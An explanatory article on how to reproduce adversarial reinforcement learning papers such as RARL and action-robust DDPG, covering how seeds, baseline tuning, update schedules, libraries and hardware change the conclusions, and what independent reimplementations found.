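# Reproducing adversarial reinforcement learning: how clipping, seeds, baselines and other implementation choices change the conclusions

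## What does an adversarial reinforcement learning paper claim, and what would reproduce it?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Adversarial reinforcement learning adds an opponent, either a second program or a fixed attack procedure, that interferes with the first program as it learns. The hope is that this will make the first program more robust. Most of the experiments use simulated robots. Papers report that the trained programs score higher, tolerate changed physics or withstand deliberate attack. These claims are independent, so a test that settles one may not settle the others.

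### The training loop

Researchers call the learning program an agent. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, such as the joint angles and speeds of a robot, and outputs an action, such as a torque for each motor. The policy, here a neural network, maps observations to actions. The simulator then moves the robot forward by a fraction of a second and gives the agent a reward, which on a running task depends mostly on forward speed. An episode lasts until the robot falls or time runs out, and the sum of its rewards is the return. A learning algorithm collects many episodes and adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

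Training involves randomness in the network's initial weights, the robot's starting pose and its actions. A seed is the number that fixes these random choices. One complete training from one seed is a training run, and it produces one finished agent, which researchers can test for any number of episodes. The number of training runs is easy to confuse with the number of test episodes. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) reports results from 50 policies per task, trained from different seeds. For PPO agents, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives main results from 50 test episodes of a single finished agent, and shows the variation between training runs separately, in plots of at least 15 agents per method.

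The standard tasks run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Hopper is a flat, one-legged robot with three motorised hinges that has to hop forward. HalfCheetah is a flat, two-legged runner with six motorised joints. InvertedPendulum is a cart that has to keep a pole upright by moving left and right. Six learning algorithms recur:

- TRPO (Trust Region Policy Optimization) improves the policy in small steps, with a limit on how far each step may shift the probabilities of its actions.
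- PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) gets a similar effect more cheaply, by clipping the ratio between an action's new and old probability in the learning rule.
- DDPG (Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient) trains one network to output a single action for each state and another, the critic, to estimate the return that follows.
- TD3 (Twin Delayed DDPG) trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, because DDPG's single critic tends to guess too high.
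- SAC (Soft Actor-Critic) gives the policy extra credit for keeping its actions varied.
- DQN (Deep Q-Network) estimates the value of every action on a finite list and takes the best, which suits video games better than motor torques.

(PPO's clipping acts on a probability ratio during learning. Cutting a robot's action back to the range its motors accept is a different operation with the same name.)

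### The max-min objective

Pinto and colleagues called their method RARL and set it up as a game. The protagonist learns the task. The adversary has a policy of its own, and its reward at every step is the protagonist's reward with the sign reversed. Training looks for

$$\max_{\mu}\;\min_{\nu}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t, b_t)\right]$$

where $\mu$ is the protagonist's policy and $\nu$ the adversary's. At step $t$ the simulated world is in state $s_t$, the protagonist takes action $a_t$, the adversary takes action $b_t$, and $r$ is the reward that results. $T$ is the number of steps in the episode. The sum is the return, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes its average over the random draws. The formula reads from the inside out. For any given protagonist, the minimum picks the adversary that hurts it most, and the maximum then picks the protagonist whose worst result is best.

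The worst case is a minimum over permitted adversaries, so it has no meaning until someone states a limit on the adversary's strength. Pinto and colleagues note that an adversary with zero force reduces the problem to ordinary reinforcement learning, while an unreasonably strong one can always prevent the protagonist from doing the task. Two papers that allow adversaries of different strengths therefore address different problems, even if their formulas are the same.

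Nobody computes that minimum exactly for a neural network. RARL updates the protagonist for a while against a frozen adversary, then freezes the protagonist and updates the adversary, and repeats. Evaluation has the same limitation. A paper's reported worst-case return is the return under the strongest attack its authors found, so the true worst case is at least as bad, apart from sampling noise.

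### Where the adversary acts

The adversary can push on the robot's body, tamper with the commands to its motors, or falsify the readings from its sensors. Hopper is the example for each type of attack.

In RARL, the adversary applies a two-dimensional force to Hopper's foot, and the policy it learned makes physical sense. The adversary pushed horizontally against the motion when the robot was in the air, and pushed to counteract gravity and reduce friction when the foot was on the ground.

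In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) gave the adversary the same controls as the protagonist, which in Hopper are three torques. In one version of the method, the adversary's torques replace the protagonist's with a fixed probability at each step (0.1 in the setting they chose). In the other, the motors always receive a blend of the two sets. They liken the replacement to a sudden push and the blend to a constant force, such as the drag of a heavier body.

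Zhang and colleagues' adversary alters the policy's observations and leaves the motors and physics unchanged. In Hopper, the policy receives 11 numbers, the positions and velocities of the robot's parts. Once these are rescaled to a common range, the adversary may shift each by at most ε, the perturbation budget, which Zhang and colleagues set at 0.075 for Hopper. The shift doesn't change the robot's true position, but the policy chooses its torques based on the false reading.

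The method that defends best against one kind of disturbance is not always one trained against that kind. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained a range of existing methods and exposed the finished agents to a common set of disturbances. Among the methods that learn by interacting with the simulator, the best performer under disturbed actions was one whose training adversary alters only observations. The paper adds that the ranking depends on the task and the particular disturbance, so the result does not mean that training against a different kind of disturbance is generally better.

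### The three claims

The simplest claim is that adversarial training raises clean return, the return with no adversary present and the physics unchanged. Pinto and colleagues reported a higher average clean return than their TRPO baseline on four tasks, and Tessler and colleagues reported gains over DDPG on most of theirs. This is also the oddest claim, because the max-min formula does not optimise clean return, and preparing for the worst might be expected to reduce performance in ordinary conditions. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the adversary acts as a regulariser, keeping the network from fitting its training conditions too closely. They also found that an adversary can supply useful exploration. On Hopper, the replacement version beat the baseline even with no other exploration noise. If the gain comes from exploration, a simpler source of noise might produce it too, and the clean-return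 result would be little evidence about adversaries.

The next claim is that adversarial training improves performance when the physics changes. Researchers train at the standard mass and friction and then test at other values. Pinto and colleagues expect a gain because an error in the model of the world looks like an extra force. Higher friction, for instance, acts like a push at the point of contact against the direction of motion. This is a hypothesis about transfer, since the RARL adversary never changes a mass or a friction coefficient during training. Even a perfect solution of the max-min problem would not guarantee this gain.

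The last claim, about worst-case return, is the one the formula describes. It is always qualified by the limit on the adversary's strength and the attack used to measure the return.

An invented example shows how the claims come apart. Suppose that two methods and a baseline, all trained on the same task, give these returns:

| Agent | Clean return | Average return over changed masses | Return under the strongest attack found |
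| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 3,000 | 2,200 | 800 |
| Method A | 3,300 | 2,600 | 700 |
| Method B | 2,800 | 1,900 | 1,900 |

Method A beats the baseline in ordinary conditions and with changed masses, but does slightly worse under attack. Method B more than doubles the baseline's return under attack, but does worse than the baseline in the other two conditions. A paper could truthfully call either method "more robust", because A does better with changed masses and B does better under attack.

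Real results show the same pattern. On Walker2d, a two-legged relative of Hopper, Zhang and colleagues' ordinary PPO agent had a clean return of about 4,620, and one version of their defended agent had 4,487. Under the strongest of five attacks, the ordinary agent's return fell to 914 and the defended agent's to 2,076.

A small example from the same paper shows why such a trade-off can be unavoidable. In each of three states, one of two actions earns a reward of 1 and the other earns nothing. The best ordinary policy always takes the rewarded action. If an adversary falsifies the observations so that they always show a state where the other action is rewarded, this policy earns zero. A policy that picks actions at random performs poorly when observations are accurate, but it loses nothing to the adversary because it ignores its observations.

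The changed-physics claim can be about either average or worst performance over a grid of masses and frictions. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for robust methods, reports both on a scale where plain TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3, a specialised robust method, scores 1. On Hopper, RARL scored 0.50 at the worst point of the grid but −0.99 on average. On HalfCheetah and Walker, it also beat TD3 at the worst point and lost to it on average, while on the other two tasks it beat TD3 by both measures. The worst case in *RRLS* is the worst physics on the grid, with no attacker present during the test, so the 0.50 doesn't measure how RARL would perform against a learned attack.

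### Four kinds of check

*Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) cites a definition of reproducibility as independent investigators drawing the same conclusions from the original documentation. In adversarial reinforcement learning, the conclusion is usually that a method beats a baseline by roughly a given amount on certain tasks. This standard is more useful than requiring identical returns, which a second team will not get because a different seed or machine is enough to change them.

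Plain descriptions of what a team did are safer than the standard terms, because sources use different terms for the same work. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, reserve "reproducibility" for a different team running the authors' own code, and "replicability" for a team that writes its own code or gathers its own data. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report on a conference's reproducibility programme, classes reimplementation as "robust" work, which is confusing in a field that studies robustness.

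Rerunning the original code is the easiest check. Using the original seeds confirms that the published numbers came from that code. Using fresh seeds can also refute any of the three claims, if the gain came from a few lucky training runs. Neither rerun can expose a mistake in the code, such as a handicapped baseline or a weak attack, because the rerun repeats it. Raff and colleagues point out that a result can be strictly reproducible and still meaningless. Their example comes from metric learning, where researchers train a network to judge how similar two items are. Papers there had changed layers and optimisers along with the method they were proposing, and so credited the method with misleadingly large gains.

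Reimplementation means writing new code from the paper's description. For *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) did not look at the original code even where it had been released, so that differences between code and paper could not influence the attempt. A successful reimplementation is strong evidence that the idea as described is enough to produce the gain, without help from a hidden detail of one program. Reimplementation works best for claims about clean return and changed physics, where the test is simple. For worst-case return, the second team also has to rebuild the attack, and a badly built attack makes any agent look robust. A failed reimplementation is harder to interpret, because a lower return could mean that the claim is false, that the paper omits a setting that matters, or that the new code contains a bug.

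Re-evaluation keeps the method or the trained agent and changes the test. It can extend or overturn a claim about changed physics by trying masses and frictions that the original paper left out. A single attack that drives the return below a published worst-case figure refutes that figure, whereas failed attacks, however many, only make it more credible. Results can depend heavily on the choice of attack, even within one paper. Zhang and colleagues' ordinary PPO agent on Hopper scored 3,168 points without an attack, 2,915 under random noise and 734 under their strongest attack.

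Showing that an agent's worst case is worse than reported does not refute the claim that it is more robust than the baseline, because the baseline's worst case may also be worse than reported. Both agents need equally thorough attacks, and using the same attack on both does not ensure that. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, report that the settings that produce the strongest learned attacker against one agent are often ineffective against another. They trained 2,328 attackers per agent, where earlier work typically used between 30 and 200. They also propose a defence, which performs best in that test, so they have a stake in the result.

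Retuning the baseline tests whether the original comparison was fair, without changing the new method's results. Most learning algorithms depend heavily on settings such as the size of each update, and researchers have more reason to search for good settings for their own method. Suppose a second team retunes the baseline in the invented table and its clean return rises from 3,000 to 3,400. Method A still scores 3,300, as published, but it no longer beats the baseline on clean return. Its advantage with changed masses or under attack could disappear too, but the second team would have to measure the retuned baseline in those conditions to find out. If the gain survives, there is better reason to credit the adversary with it, although retuning doesn't test whether the attacks were strong enough.

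Actual studies mix these checks, so it is easy to read too much into their results. Chen and colleagues trained each method from five seeds with its own training procedure, froze the agents and tested them all on the same disturbances. Over their main set, robust methods led standard ones by 10.3 points of normalised score under the mildest disturbances and by 5.1 under the harshest. That supports the broad idea that robust training helps, but the average pools adversarial methods with others that have no adversary, so it doesn't confirm any single paper's claim. For RRLS, Zouitine and colleagues built RARL on TD3, where the original used TRPO, and chose their own grid of masses and frictions. Their negative average on Hopper is evidence about how RARL behaves under these new conditions, but it doesn't show that the 2017 experiment would fail if repeated.

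## How is a reimplementation checked against the original paper?

When a reimplementation disagrees with the original paper, working in a fixed order helps the second team find out whether the claim, the paper's description or the new code is wrong. The team first states the claim precisely, lists every setting, matches the version of the simulated task and reproduces the baseline. It then adds the adversary and runs the original test. The action-robust method of Tessler and colleagues is a good example because its paper comes with a search over settings, pseudocode and public code, and the written descriptions don't quite agree.

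### Stating the claim

Tessler and colleagues call the replacement version of their method PR-MDP and the blended version NR-MDP. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of a reinforcement learning task.) Both have an adversary weight, α, which is the replacement probability in PR-MDP. In NR-MDP it sets the adversary's share of the blended action,

$$(1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\,\bar{a}$$

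where $a$ is the protagonist's action and $\bar{a}$ the adversary's.

Tessler and colleagues broadly claim that both versions beat DDPG on most tasks, with or without disturbances. A reimplementer needs a narrower claim to check, such as that on Hopper-v2, NR-MDP agents trained with α = 0.1 earn a higher average return than DDPG agents when the robot's mass differs from its training value. The reimplementer also needs to specify the test. In their search over settings on Hopper, Tessler and colleagues trained each configuration from five seeds and ran the final policies for 100 episodes, at masses not used in training and without an adversary. If a second team added a learned attacker, a low return would not count against this claim, because the test would measure something else.

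Tessler and colleagues chose their settings on Hopper and then used them on the other tasks. When researchers choose among many configurations by their results, the best scores tend to be partly luck, so fresh runs on Hopper may score lower even if the new code is perfect. The other tasks don't have this problem. In the published results for one of them, InvertedPendulum, PR-MDP did worse than its non-robust counterpart, perhaps because the adversary was too strong for a balancing task. This failure is also worth reproducing, because if PR-MDP wins on InvertedPendulum in the new code, that code probably differs from the original somewhere.

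### Listing the settings

The reimplementer next lists every setting in a table, with separate columns for its value in the main text, the appendix and the released code. This is tedious, but it reveals conflicts that a merged list would hide.

One such conflict in the action-robust paper concerns how often the adversary learns. The main text describes training the actor (the protagonist's network) for N gradient steps and then the adversary for one. The table of settings considered lists N = 2, 5, 10 and 20. Tessler and colleagues chose a ratio of 10:1 for PR-MDP and 1:1 for NR-MDP, but the table doesn't include N = 1.

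The ratio of actor to adversary updates matters because, for the same number of actor updates, an adversary trained at 1:1 gets ten times as many updates as one trained at 10:1. Tessler and colleagues warn that slight changes in the settings can radically change performance for NR-MDP.

The pseudocode in the appendix leaves the ratio of actor to adversary updates unclear. It opens three nested loops, over episodes, time steps and the N updates, but closes only two, both after the adversary's update. If the missing closing line belongs there too, the adversary updates once per pass of the innermost loop, so the ratio is 1:1 whatever the value of N, which contradicts the main text. If it belongs just before the adversary's update, the actor gets N updates for each of the adversary's, as the main text describes. The first reading might explain where the 1:1 came from, but the pseudocode may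 only be a sketch. Its update lines also omit the learning rate and don't show that the actor should raise the estimated return while the adversary should lower it.

There are at least three explanations. The table may have left out N = 1, the NR-MDP experiments may have updated the adversary inside the innermost loop, or the 1:1 may be a slip. The text, table and pseudocode aren't enough to tell which is right. The appendix also plots NR-MDP results for different training ratios, and a 1:1 curve there would mean that the table is merely incomplete. The code is in a public GitHub repository, ActionRobustRL, where a reader can check how many actor updates the training loop makes between adversary updates, and whether the repository has changed since the experiments. Until those checks are done, it is fair to call this an inconsistency in the written account, but not evidence that anything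 went wrong in the experiments.

Later papers are a poor substitute for these checks. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020) use NR-MDP with a weight of 0.1 and say the original paper recommends that value. In the section they cite, Tessler and colleagues settle on 0.1 but say that choosing settings for NR-MDP was hard and that they could not see clearly how the settings affected it. Kamalaruban and colleagues also write the weight as δ instead of α, which is easy to miss when copying values between papers.

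Kim and Shibuya (2026), in *Accelerating Action-Robust Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient via Parallel Optimization*, ran NR-MDP at both 10:1 and 1:1. This shows that 1:1 is workable, but not that the 2019 experiments used it. Training took 3.67 seconds per 1,000 steps at 10:1 and 6.54 seconds at 1:1, so they probably kept the number of actor updates constant and updated the adversary less often at 10:1. A loop with N = 10 suggests a different meaning of 10:1, with ten actor updates at every time step, but that should have made 10:1 slower than 1:1.

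A ratio alone therefore doesn't define the training schedule:

| Reading of the schedule | Actor updates per time step | Adversary updates per time step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main text with N = 10, run at every time step | 10 | 1 |
| Pseudocode with the adversary's update inside the innermost loop, N = 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Pseudocode with the adversary's update inside the innermost loop, N = 1 | 1 | 1 |
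| Kim and Shibuya's 10:1, inferred from timings and assuming one actor update per step | 1 | 0.1 |

The ratio is 10:1 in the top and bottom rows and 1:1 in the middle two. A reimplementer who copies only the ratio could still be off by a factor of ten in how much each network learns.

### Matching the version and reproducing the baseline

Tessler and colleagues used Hopper-v2, and Kim and Shibuya used Hopper-v4. The suffix marks a revision of the task, which can change the simulator or its interface. Results from Hopper-v4 are useful evidence about the method under new conditions, but the version is another possible cause of any difference from the 2019 results. A team repeating the original experiment should start with Hopper-v2 and then move to Hopper-v4.

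The next step is to reproduce the baseline, before adding an adversary. The baseline here is DDPG with parameter-space noise, which makes the agent explore by randomly shifting its network's weights. Tessler and colleagues chose this noise because it gave DDPG its best results. For NR-MDP, they chose an agent that explores with Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise, which adds a random disturbance directly to the action. The published comparison between NR-MDP and DDPG therefore changes both the adversary and the exploration noise. A careful reimplementer would train DDPG with parameter-space noise to match the paper, and again with Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise so that the baseline differs from NR-MDP only in the adversary.

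Why not train everything at once and compare the gains? The trouble is that the baseline and the adversarial agent share most of their code, and a bug in the shared part need not hurt both equally. Suppose a paper reports 3,000 for DDPG and 3,300 for PR-MDP, and a reimplementation gets 2,000 and 2,900. The gain has apparently tripled, from 300 to 900. Now suppose that the new code never applied the exploration noise. DDPG would suffer badly. PR-MDP would suffer less, because its adversary keeps forcing unexpected actions and so supplies some exploration of its own, as Tessler and colleagues found on Hopper. Once the team fixes the noise, DDPG might return to 3,000 and PR-MDP reach only 3,100. Most of the 900 would have been a side effect of the bug. (These numbers are invented, but the mechanism is a realistic one for this method.)

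A baseline that scores higher than published needs an explanation too. The original baseline may have had poor settings, in which case the published gain shrinks, or the new test may be easier, in which case the comparison is no longer the original one.

A baseline matches if the difference between the published and reproduced results is small relative to the variation between training runs. This test is weak with only a handful of runs, because the range of uncertainty is wide and almost any result can look compatible with it. If the baseline still doesn't match after a thorough search for the cause, the team can continue, but any conclusion about the adversary applies only to its own code and can't confirm or refute the published comparison.

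### Adding the adversary

Once the baseline works, the adversary should be the only new part. A simple first check is to set α to zero, which removes the adversary's influence and reduces both versions of the method to ordinary DDPG. The returns should then match the baseline's, apart from differences between runs. If they don't, some part of the new code is affecting the agent other than through the blended or replaced action.

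Tessler and colleagues also work through a toy problem that can serve as a second check. It has a single state, and the reward is the square of the action, which must lie between −1 and 1. They use it to prove that the best NR-MDP policy sometimes has to be random, but it is handy for testing code because the right answer is known. Fix the protagonist's action at 1 and set α = 0.1. The adversary should learn to play −1, and the reward should be

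$$(0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-1))^2 = 0.64.$$

If the programmer gets the sign of the adversary's update wrong, the adversary will learn to increase the reward instead of reducing it, so it will play 1 and produce a reward of 1. This mistake is easy to make because the pseudocode doesn't show the sign.

The critic is easier to get wrong without noticing. In ordinary DDPG, the critic's training target is the reward plus the discounted value of the protagonist's next action. In PR-MDP, it must allow for the chance that the adversary acts next:

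$$r + \gamma\left[(1-\alpha)\,Q(s', \mu(s')) + \alpha\,Q(s', \bar{\mu}(s'))\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ the next state, $Q$ the critic's estimate of future return, and $\gamma$ a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The protagonist's policy is $\mu$ and the adversary's is $\bar{\mu}$. In NR-MDP, the critic instead evaluates the blend of the two next actions. A programmer who changes the action sent to the robot but keeps DDPG's critic will see no error message. The agent will train, and may do well, but its critic will estimate returns as if the protagonist had full control from the next step onwards.

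After these checks, the team trains with the published α and runs the original test, with the same masses, number of episodes and way of averaging. If the results differ from the paper's, a change in the test can't be the cause. The team can test new masses or an added attacker later and report those results separately.

### Tracing a discrepancy

If the baseline matches but the NR-MDP result does not, and the original code runs, comparing the two programs directly is faster than changing settings and retraining. *How Stable are Baselines* (Janssens, 2025) describes differential testing, a software engineering technique in which a tester gives two implementations of the same function the same input and compares the outputs. For action-robust DDPG, a team could load identical network weights into both programs, feed them the same batch of stored experience, and compare the critic's target,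 the two gradients and the weights after one update. The first quantity that differs shows where to look for the cause. Because this test requires no training run, variation between seeds can't affect the result.

If the original code no longer runs, or if single updates agree but the trained agents still differ, the team has to compare training runs. It starts with its own version, changes one setting to the original's value, and trains again from several seeds. If the gap in return closes, the team should also put its own value of that setting into the original configuration and check whether the gap reappears. A change in return no larger than the usual difference between runs doesn't show that the setting caused the gap.

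It is hard to change one setting at a time when a single parameter affects several things. In the pseudocode's loop, raising N from 1 to 10 changes the ratio of actor to adversary updates, but it also gives the actor ten times as many updates per time step. To test the ratio alone, the team has to hold the actor's updates constant and vary only the adversary's. Tessler and colleagues had a similar problem when they reversed the schedule so that the adversary received more updates than the actor. Performance fell, although their theory had predicted no change for PR-MDP. They suggest this may be because the total number of training steps stayed the same, so the actor received fewer updates. Their experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a stronger adversary from that of an undertrained actor.

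Kim and Shibuya's comparison looks cleaner on this point, if their timings are what they appear to be. They report that updating the adversary less often usually reduces robustness, and their own method matches the 1:1 agent's robustness in roughly the time that 10:1 takes. Their method drops the adversary network and tries every combination of maximum and minimum torque, which is eight candidates for Hopper's three motors. The comparison suggests that the ratio matters on Hopper-v4, but they had an interest in showing that 10:1 falls short, and they don't state how many training runs they used.

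Changing one setting at a time can also miss interactions between settings. The weight α and the update ratio both affect the adversary's strength, so changing the ratio from 10:1 to 1:1 may have a large effect at α = 0.2 and a negligible one at α = 0.01. If no single change closes the gap, the next step is to test combinations of settings with related effects, which are far fewer than all possible combinations.

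### Different codebases for the same algorithm

These checks are needed because different codebases for the same algorithm could produce very different returns, as Henderson and colleagues showed in 2017 in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*.

The problem persists in newer code. In 2025, Hundal and colleagues ran PPO with its original settings on 56 Atari games, using five popular libraries of ready-made algorithms. According to Janssens, the implementations from Stable Baselines 3, CleanRL and OpenAI Baselines beat human scores in half of the experiments, while those from RLlib and Tianshou did so in less than 15%. A researcher comparing a new method with PPO could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which library they used.

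Janssens's master's thesis at Leiden University compares PPO, TD3 and SAC in Stable Baselines 3, CleanRL and TorchRL, with five training runs for each condition. Janssens first gave each implementation the settings from the algorithm's original paper, and the results largely matched the published ones. Janssens then ran each implementation with every framework's default settings in turn, so that no single set of defaults could favour its own library. Implementations with identical settings sometimes produced significantly different returns. The ranking of the three algorithms mostly stayed the same across frameworks under shared settings, but the results differed widely when each framework used its own defaults.

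Some of the differences in the code were deliberate changes to stabilise training, and others departed from the original formulas or were mistakes. Janssens adds that translating settings between frameworks may account for part of the gap, since matching one library's options to another's involves judgement. Janssens also cites a recommendation of at least 20 runs for one common statistical test, so with only five runs, the individual differences are less certain than the overall pattern.

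If a team builds its adversarial method on CleanRL and takes its baseline from Stable Baselines 3, a gain could come entirely from differences between the libraries. Building both agents on the same code rules out that explanation. The mostly stable rankings are mildly reassuring for such comparisons, but Janssens studied ordinary algorithms. An adversary adds a second network and a training schedule, and implementations can differ on both.

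Results can also differ between versions of a single framework. Stable Baselines switched machine-learning libraries, from TensorFlow to PyTorch, between its second and third versions. Janssens points to a public report that A2C, another standard algorithm, performed differently on some tasks after the switch. The name "Stable Baselines" alone is therefore not enough to identify the code a paper used.

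### Hardware and software environments

Even the same code with the same seed may not produce the same agent on another machine. Graphics processors (GPUs) can add numbers in different orders, which changes the last digits of a result. In reinforcement learning, this difference can grow because a slightly different network eventually chooses a different action, after which the agent sees different states and learns from different data.

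In *CAMP in the Odyssey*, Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) use their method, CAMP, to train DQN agents for certified robustness, meaning a calculated guarantee on the expected return that holds as long as the change to the observations stays within a stated size. In the appendix that accompanies their code, they warn evaluators that DQN training can be highly unstable and that the quality of the agents may vary with the GPU and the system environment. They also list the versions of Python, the GPU software and twelve major libraries. The original experiments ran on H100 GPUs in a cluster that outsiders can't access, so the team set up online containers (packaged software environments) for evaluators on machines with RTX 4090 GPUs.

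In the proposed check, scripts train one agent with CAMP and one with each of two other methods on Cartpole, a simple pole-balancing task. They then test each agent for 10,000 episodes and calculate the guarantees. This whole run takes about two and a half hours of computing. CAMP's curve should lie above the other two and closely resemble the published one. Further scripts attack the CAMP agent and one of the others, using 100 test episodes instead of the paper's 1,000.

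Fixing the environment makes an evaluator more likely to see the published pattern. It also makes the check less demanding, because a result that appears only in the supplied container would still pass. Using one agent per method is a bigger weakness. Ten thousand episodes measure that agent very precisely, but if training is as unstable as Wang and colleagues say, another run could produce a noticeably better or worse one. They don't report how much the agents differed between GPUs, so readers can't judge how large the problem is.

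When a reimplementation run on different hardware disagrees with the original, training more agents is a better first step than renting the same GPU. If the different processor only changes the rounding, its effect resembles that of a new seed, and averaging over enough training runs should remove most of it. A different library version may change what the program computes, and averaging over more runs won't remove that difference.

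## What have independent reimplementations found?

Very few people have published reimplementations of adversarial training methods, and most of those who did chose RARL. One team wrote a paper solely to reproduce the 2017 RARL results. A research group repeated part of the experiment during a project on something else, and a master's student and an engineering blogger each compared RARL with ordinary training on a task of their own. For action-robust training, the nearest equivalent to an independent reimplementation is a student project supervised by one of the method's inventors. Only one of these accounts, a workshop paper, appeared at a research venue, and the others show no sign of peer review. None combined TRPO, 50 training runs per task and a learned attacker at test time, as Pinto and colleagues did.

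### The original experiment

In RARL, both players observe the state of the robot, and each has its own network with two hidden layers of 64 units. TRPO trains them in turn, with a set number of updates per turn and a fresh batch of episodes for each update. Pinto and colleagues wanted the adversary to keep learning because a protagonist that always faces the same opponent could overfit to it. They ran 100 iterations on InvertedPendulum and 500 on the other tasks, for both RARL and the baseline.

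A reimplementer has to fill some gaps in this description. The paper doesn't state how many updates each player gets per cycle, how many episodes make up a batch, or how large the forces may be. The missing force limit is the most serious gap, because Pinto and colleagues use it to set how cautious the protagonist should become. They start from conditional value at risk, which is the average return over the worst outcomes:

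$$\mathbb{E}\left[\rho \mid \rho \le Q_p(\rho)\right]$$

Here $\rho$ is the return under randomly drawn physics, and $Q_p(\rho)$ is the value that $\rho$ falls below with probability $p$. With $p = 0.1$, the formula gives the average over the worst tenth of cases. RARL relies on the adversary to steer the robot into bad episodes instead of computing this average, and a stronger adversary has the effect of a smaller $p$. A second team that doesn't know the adversary's force limit therefore can't tell how much caution it should reproduce.

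The adversary pushes at different points in each task. The table gives those points and the return of the single best policy from each method, with standard deviations. (Swimmer is a three-link robot that moves through a thick fluid.)

| Task | Where the adversary pushes | Best TRPO policy | Best RARL policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InvertedPendulum | Centre of the pole | 1,000 ± 0 | 1,000 ± 0 |
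| HalfCheetah | Torso and both feet | 5,093 ± 44 | 5,444 ± 97 |
| Swimmer | Centre of the body | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 |
| Hopper | Foot | 3,614 ± 2.2 | 3,590 ± 7.4 |
| Walker2d | Both feet | 5,418 ± 87 | 5,854 ± 159 |

On Hopper and Swimmer, the best RARL policy did slightly worse than the best TRPO policy, even though RARL had the higher average over all 50. This could happen if the adversary mainly prevents bad training runs and does little to improve good ones. Pinto and colleagues also plotted the runs' final returns, sorted from worst to best, and reported marked gains on HalfCheetah, Swimmer and Hopper. A replication that trains one agent per method, or discards the weaker agents, could easily miss a gain that comes from preventing bad runs.

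To test changed physics, they varied mass on every task except Swimmer, where mass and friction make little difference. They varied friction on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, and both together on Hopper and HalfCheetah. RARL did better for most combinations. They published these results only as plots, so a later team can compare the shapes of the curves but has no table of returns to check against.

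For the disturbance test, they froze each trained protagonist and trained a new adversary against it. RARL again did better, which Pinto and colleagues attributed to its training against similar adversaries. That explanation is reasonable, but it limits the result to adversaries that push in roughly the same way.

Even the baseline may take some effort to match. Pinto and colleagues built RARL on rllab, an early library of reinforcement learning algorithms. In *trouble replicating trpo results*, the GitHub user cknd (2016) tried to repeat rllab's TRPO result on cart-pole balancing and got an average return of 3,200, compared with the published 4,869.8 ± 37.6. This was one person's quick attempt, using library defaults for everything the paper didn't specify. Pinto and colleagues searched for their own TRPO settings, so the problem may not have affected their results.

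### A reimplementation with TD3 and PPO

Virji, Alhosh and Lo tested RARL in an undated paper with the same title as the original. The paper has no listed venue, and a note that the authors split the work equally suggests it was a course project. They replaced TRPO with either TD3 or PPO and used three of the original five tasks: InvertedPendulum, HalfCheetah and Hopper.

They wrote the alternating training loop from scratch. They adapted tutorials and existing code for the two learning algorithms, and used Pinto and colleagues' modified versions of the tasks, with the adversary pushing at the same points. Their work is therefore a good check on whether the training procedure works in new code, but it can't reveal a mistake in how the simulated tasks apply the forces, because the reimplementation would contain the same mistake.

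For each algorithm, the baseline had the same settings as the RARL agent and no adversary. Virji and colleagues averaged their learning curves over five training runs. The curves for RARL and the baseline were similar in most tasks, although RARL often reached a higher peak and learned a clearly better policy on HalfCheetah with TD3. They then tested the finished agents for 100 episodes with no disturbance:

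| Algorithm and task | Baseline | RARL | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TD3, InvertedPendulum | 1000.00 ± 0.00 | 1000.00 ± 0.00 | 0 |
| TD3, HalfCheetah | 4563.53 ± 233.75 | 5121.98 ± 153.83 | +558 (12%) |
| TD3, Hopper | 3262.41 ± 9.46 | 3436.27 ± 4.59 | +174 (5%) |
| PPO, InvertedPendulum | 977.08 ± 100.48 | 1000.00 ± 0.00 | +23 (2%) |
| PPO, HalfCheetah | 668.07 ± 110.71 | 685.59 ± 437.20 | +18 (3%) |
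| PPO, Hopper | 704.73 ± 260.15 | 1878.63 ± 969.02 | +1,174 (167%) |

They also changed the mass of the pole in InvertedPendulum and of the torso in Hopper and HalfCheetah, but didn't vary friction. With TD3, the RARL agents handled these changes much better than the baseline, especially on InvertedPendulum. With PPO, RARL did clearly better than the baseline on InvertedPendulum and Hopper, and about the same on HalfCheetah.

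The last test applied random forces at every time step and raised their maximum strength in stages. On InvertedPendulum the force could point in any direction. On HalfCheetah and Hopper it always had a backward component, because a forward push would have helped the robot. RARL agents had higher average returns than the baseline in every TD3 comparison, and equal or higher returns with PPO.

### How far this agrees with the original

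Virji and colleagues conclude that their study agrees with the original on all counts and that the findings extend to other learning algorithms, but their results support only part of these conclusions.

The best evidence for RARL comes from TD3 on HalfCheetah, where RARL does better in both the learning curves over five runs and the final test. RARL also does better with TD3 on Hopper, but the gain is smaller. The ± figures in the table make both gains look more certain than they are, because they measure variation between test episodes, not between training runs.

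Both agents scored the maximum on InvertedPendulum with TD3, so the task can't show a gain in clean return. Pinto and colleagues left it out of their learning curves for a similar reason. The task is informative again when the mass changes, because the baseline can then score below the maximum.

With PPO, the two HalfCheetah agents differ by about 18 points. The standard error of that difference is about 45 points, given how much the RARL agent varied from episode to episode, so even these two particular agents can't be told apart. The Hopper gain is large, but the PPO baseline there is very weak.

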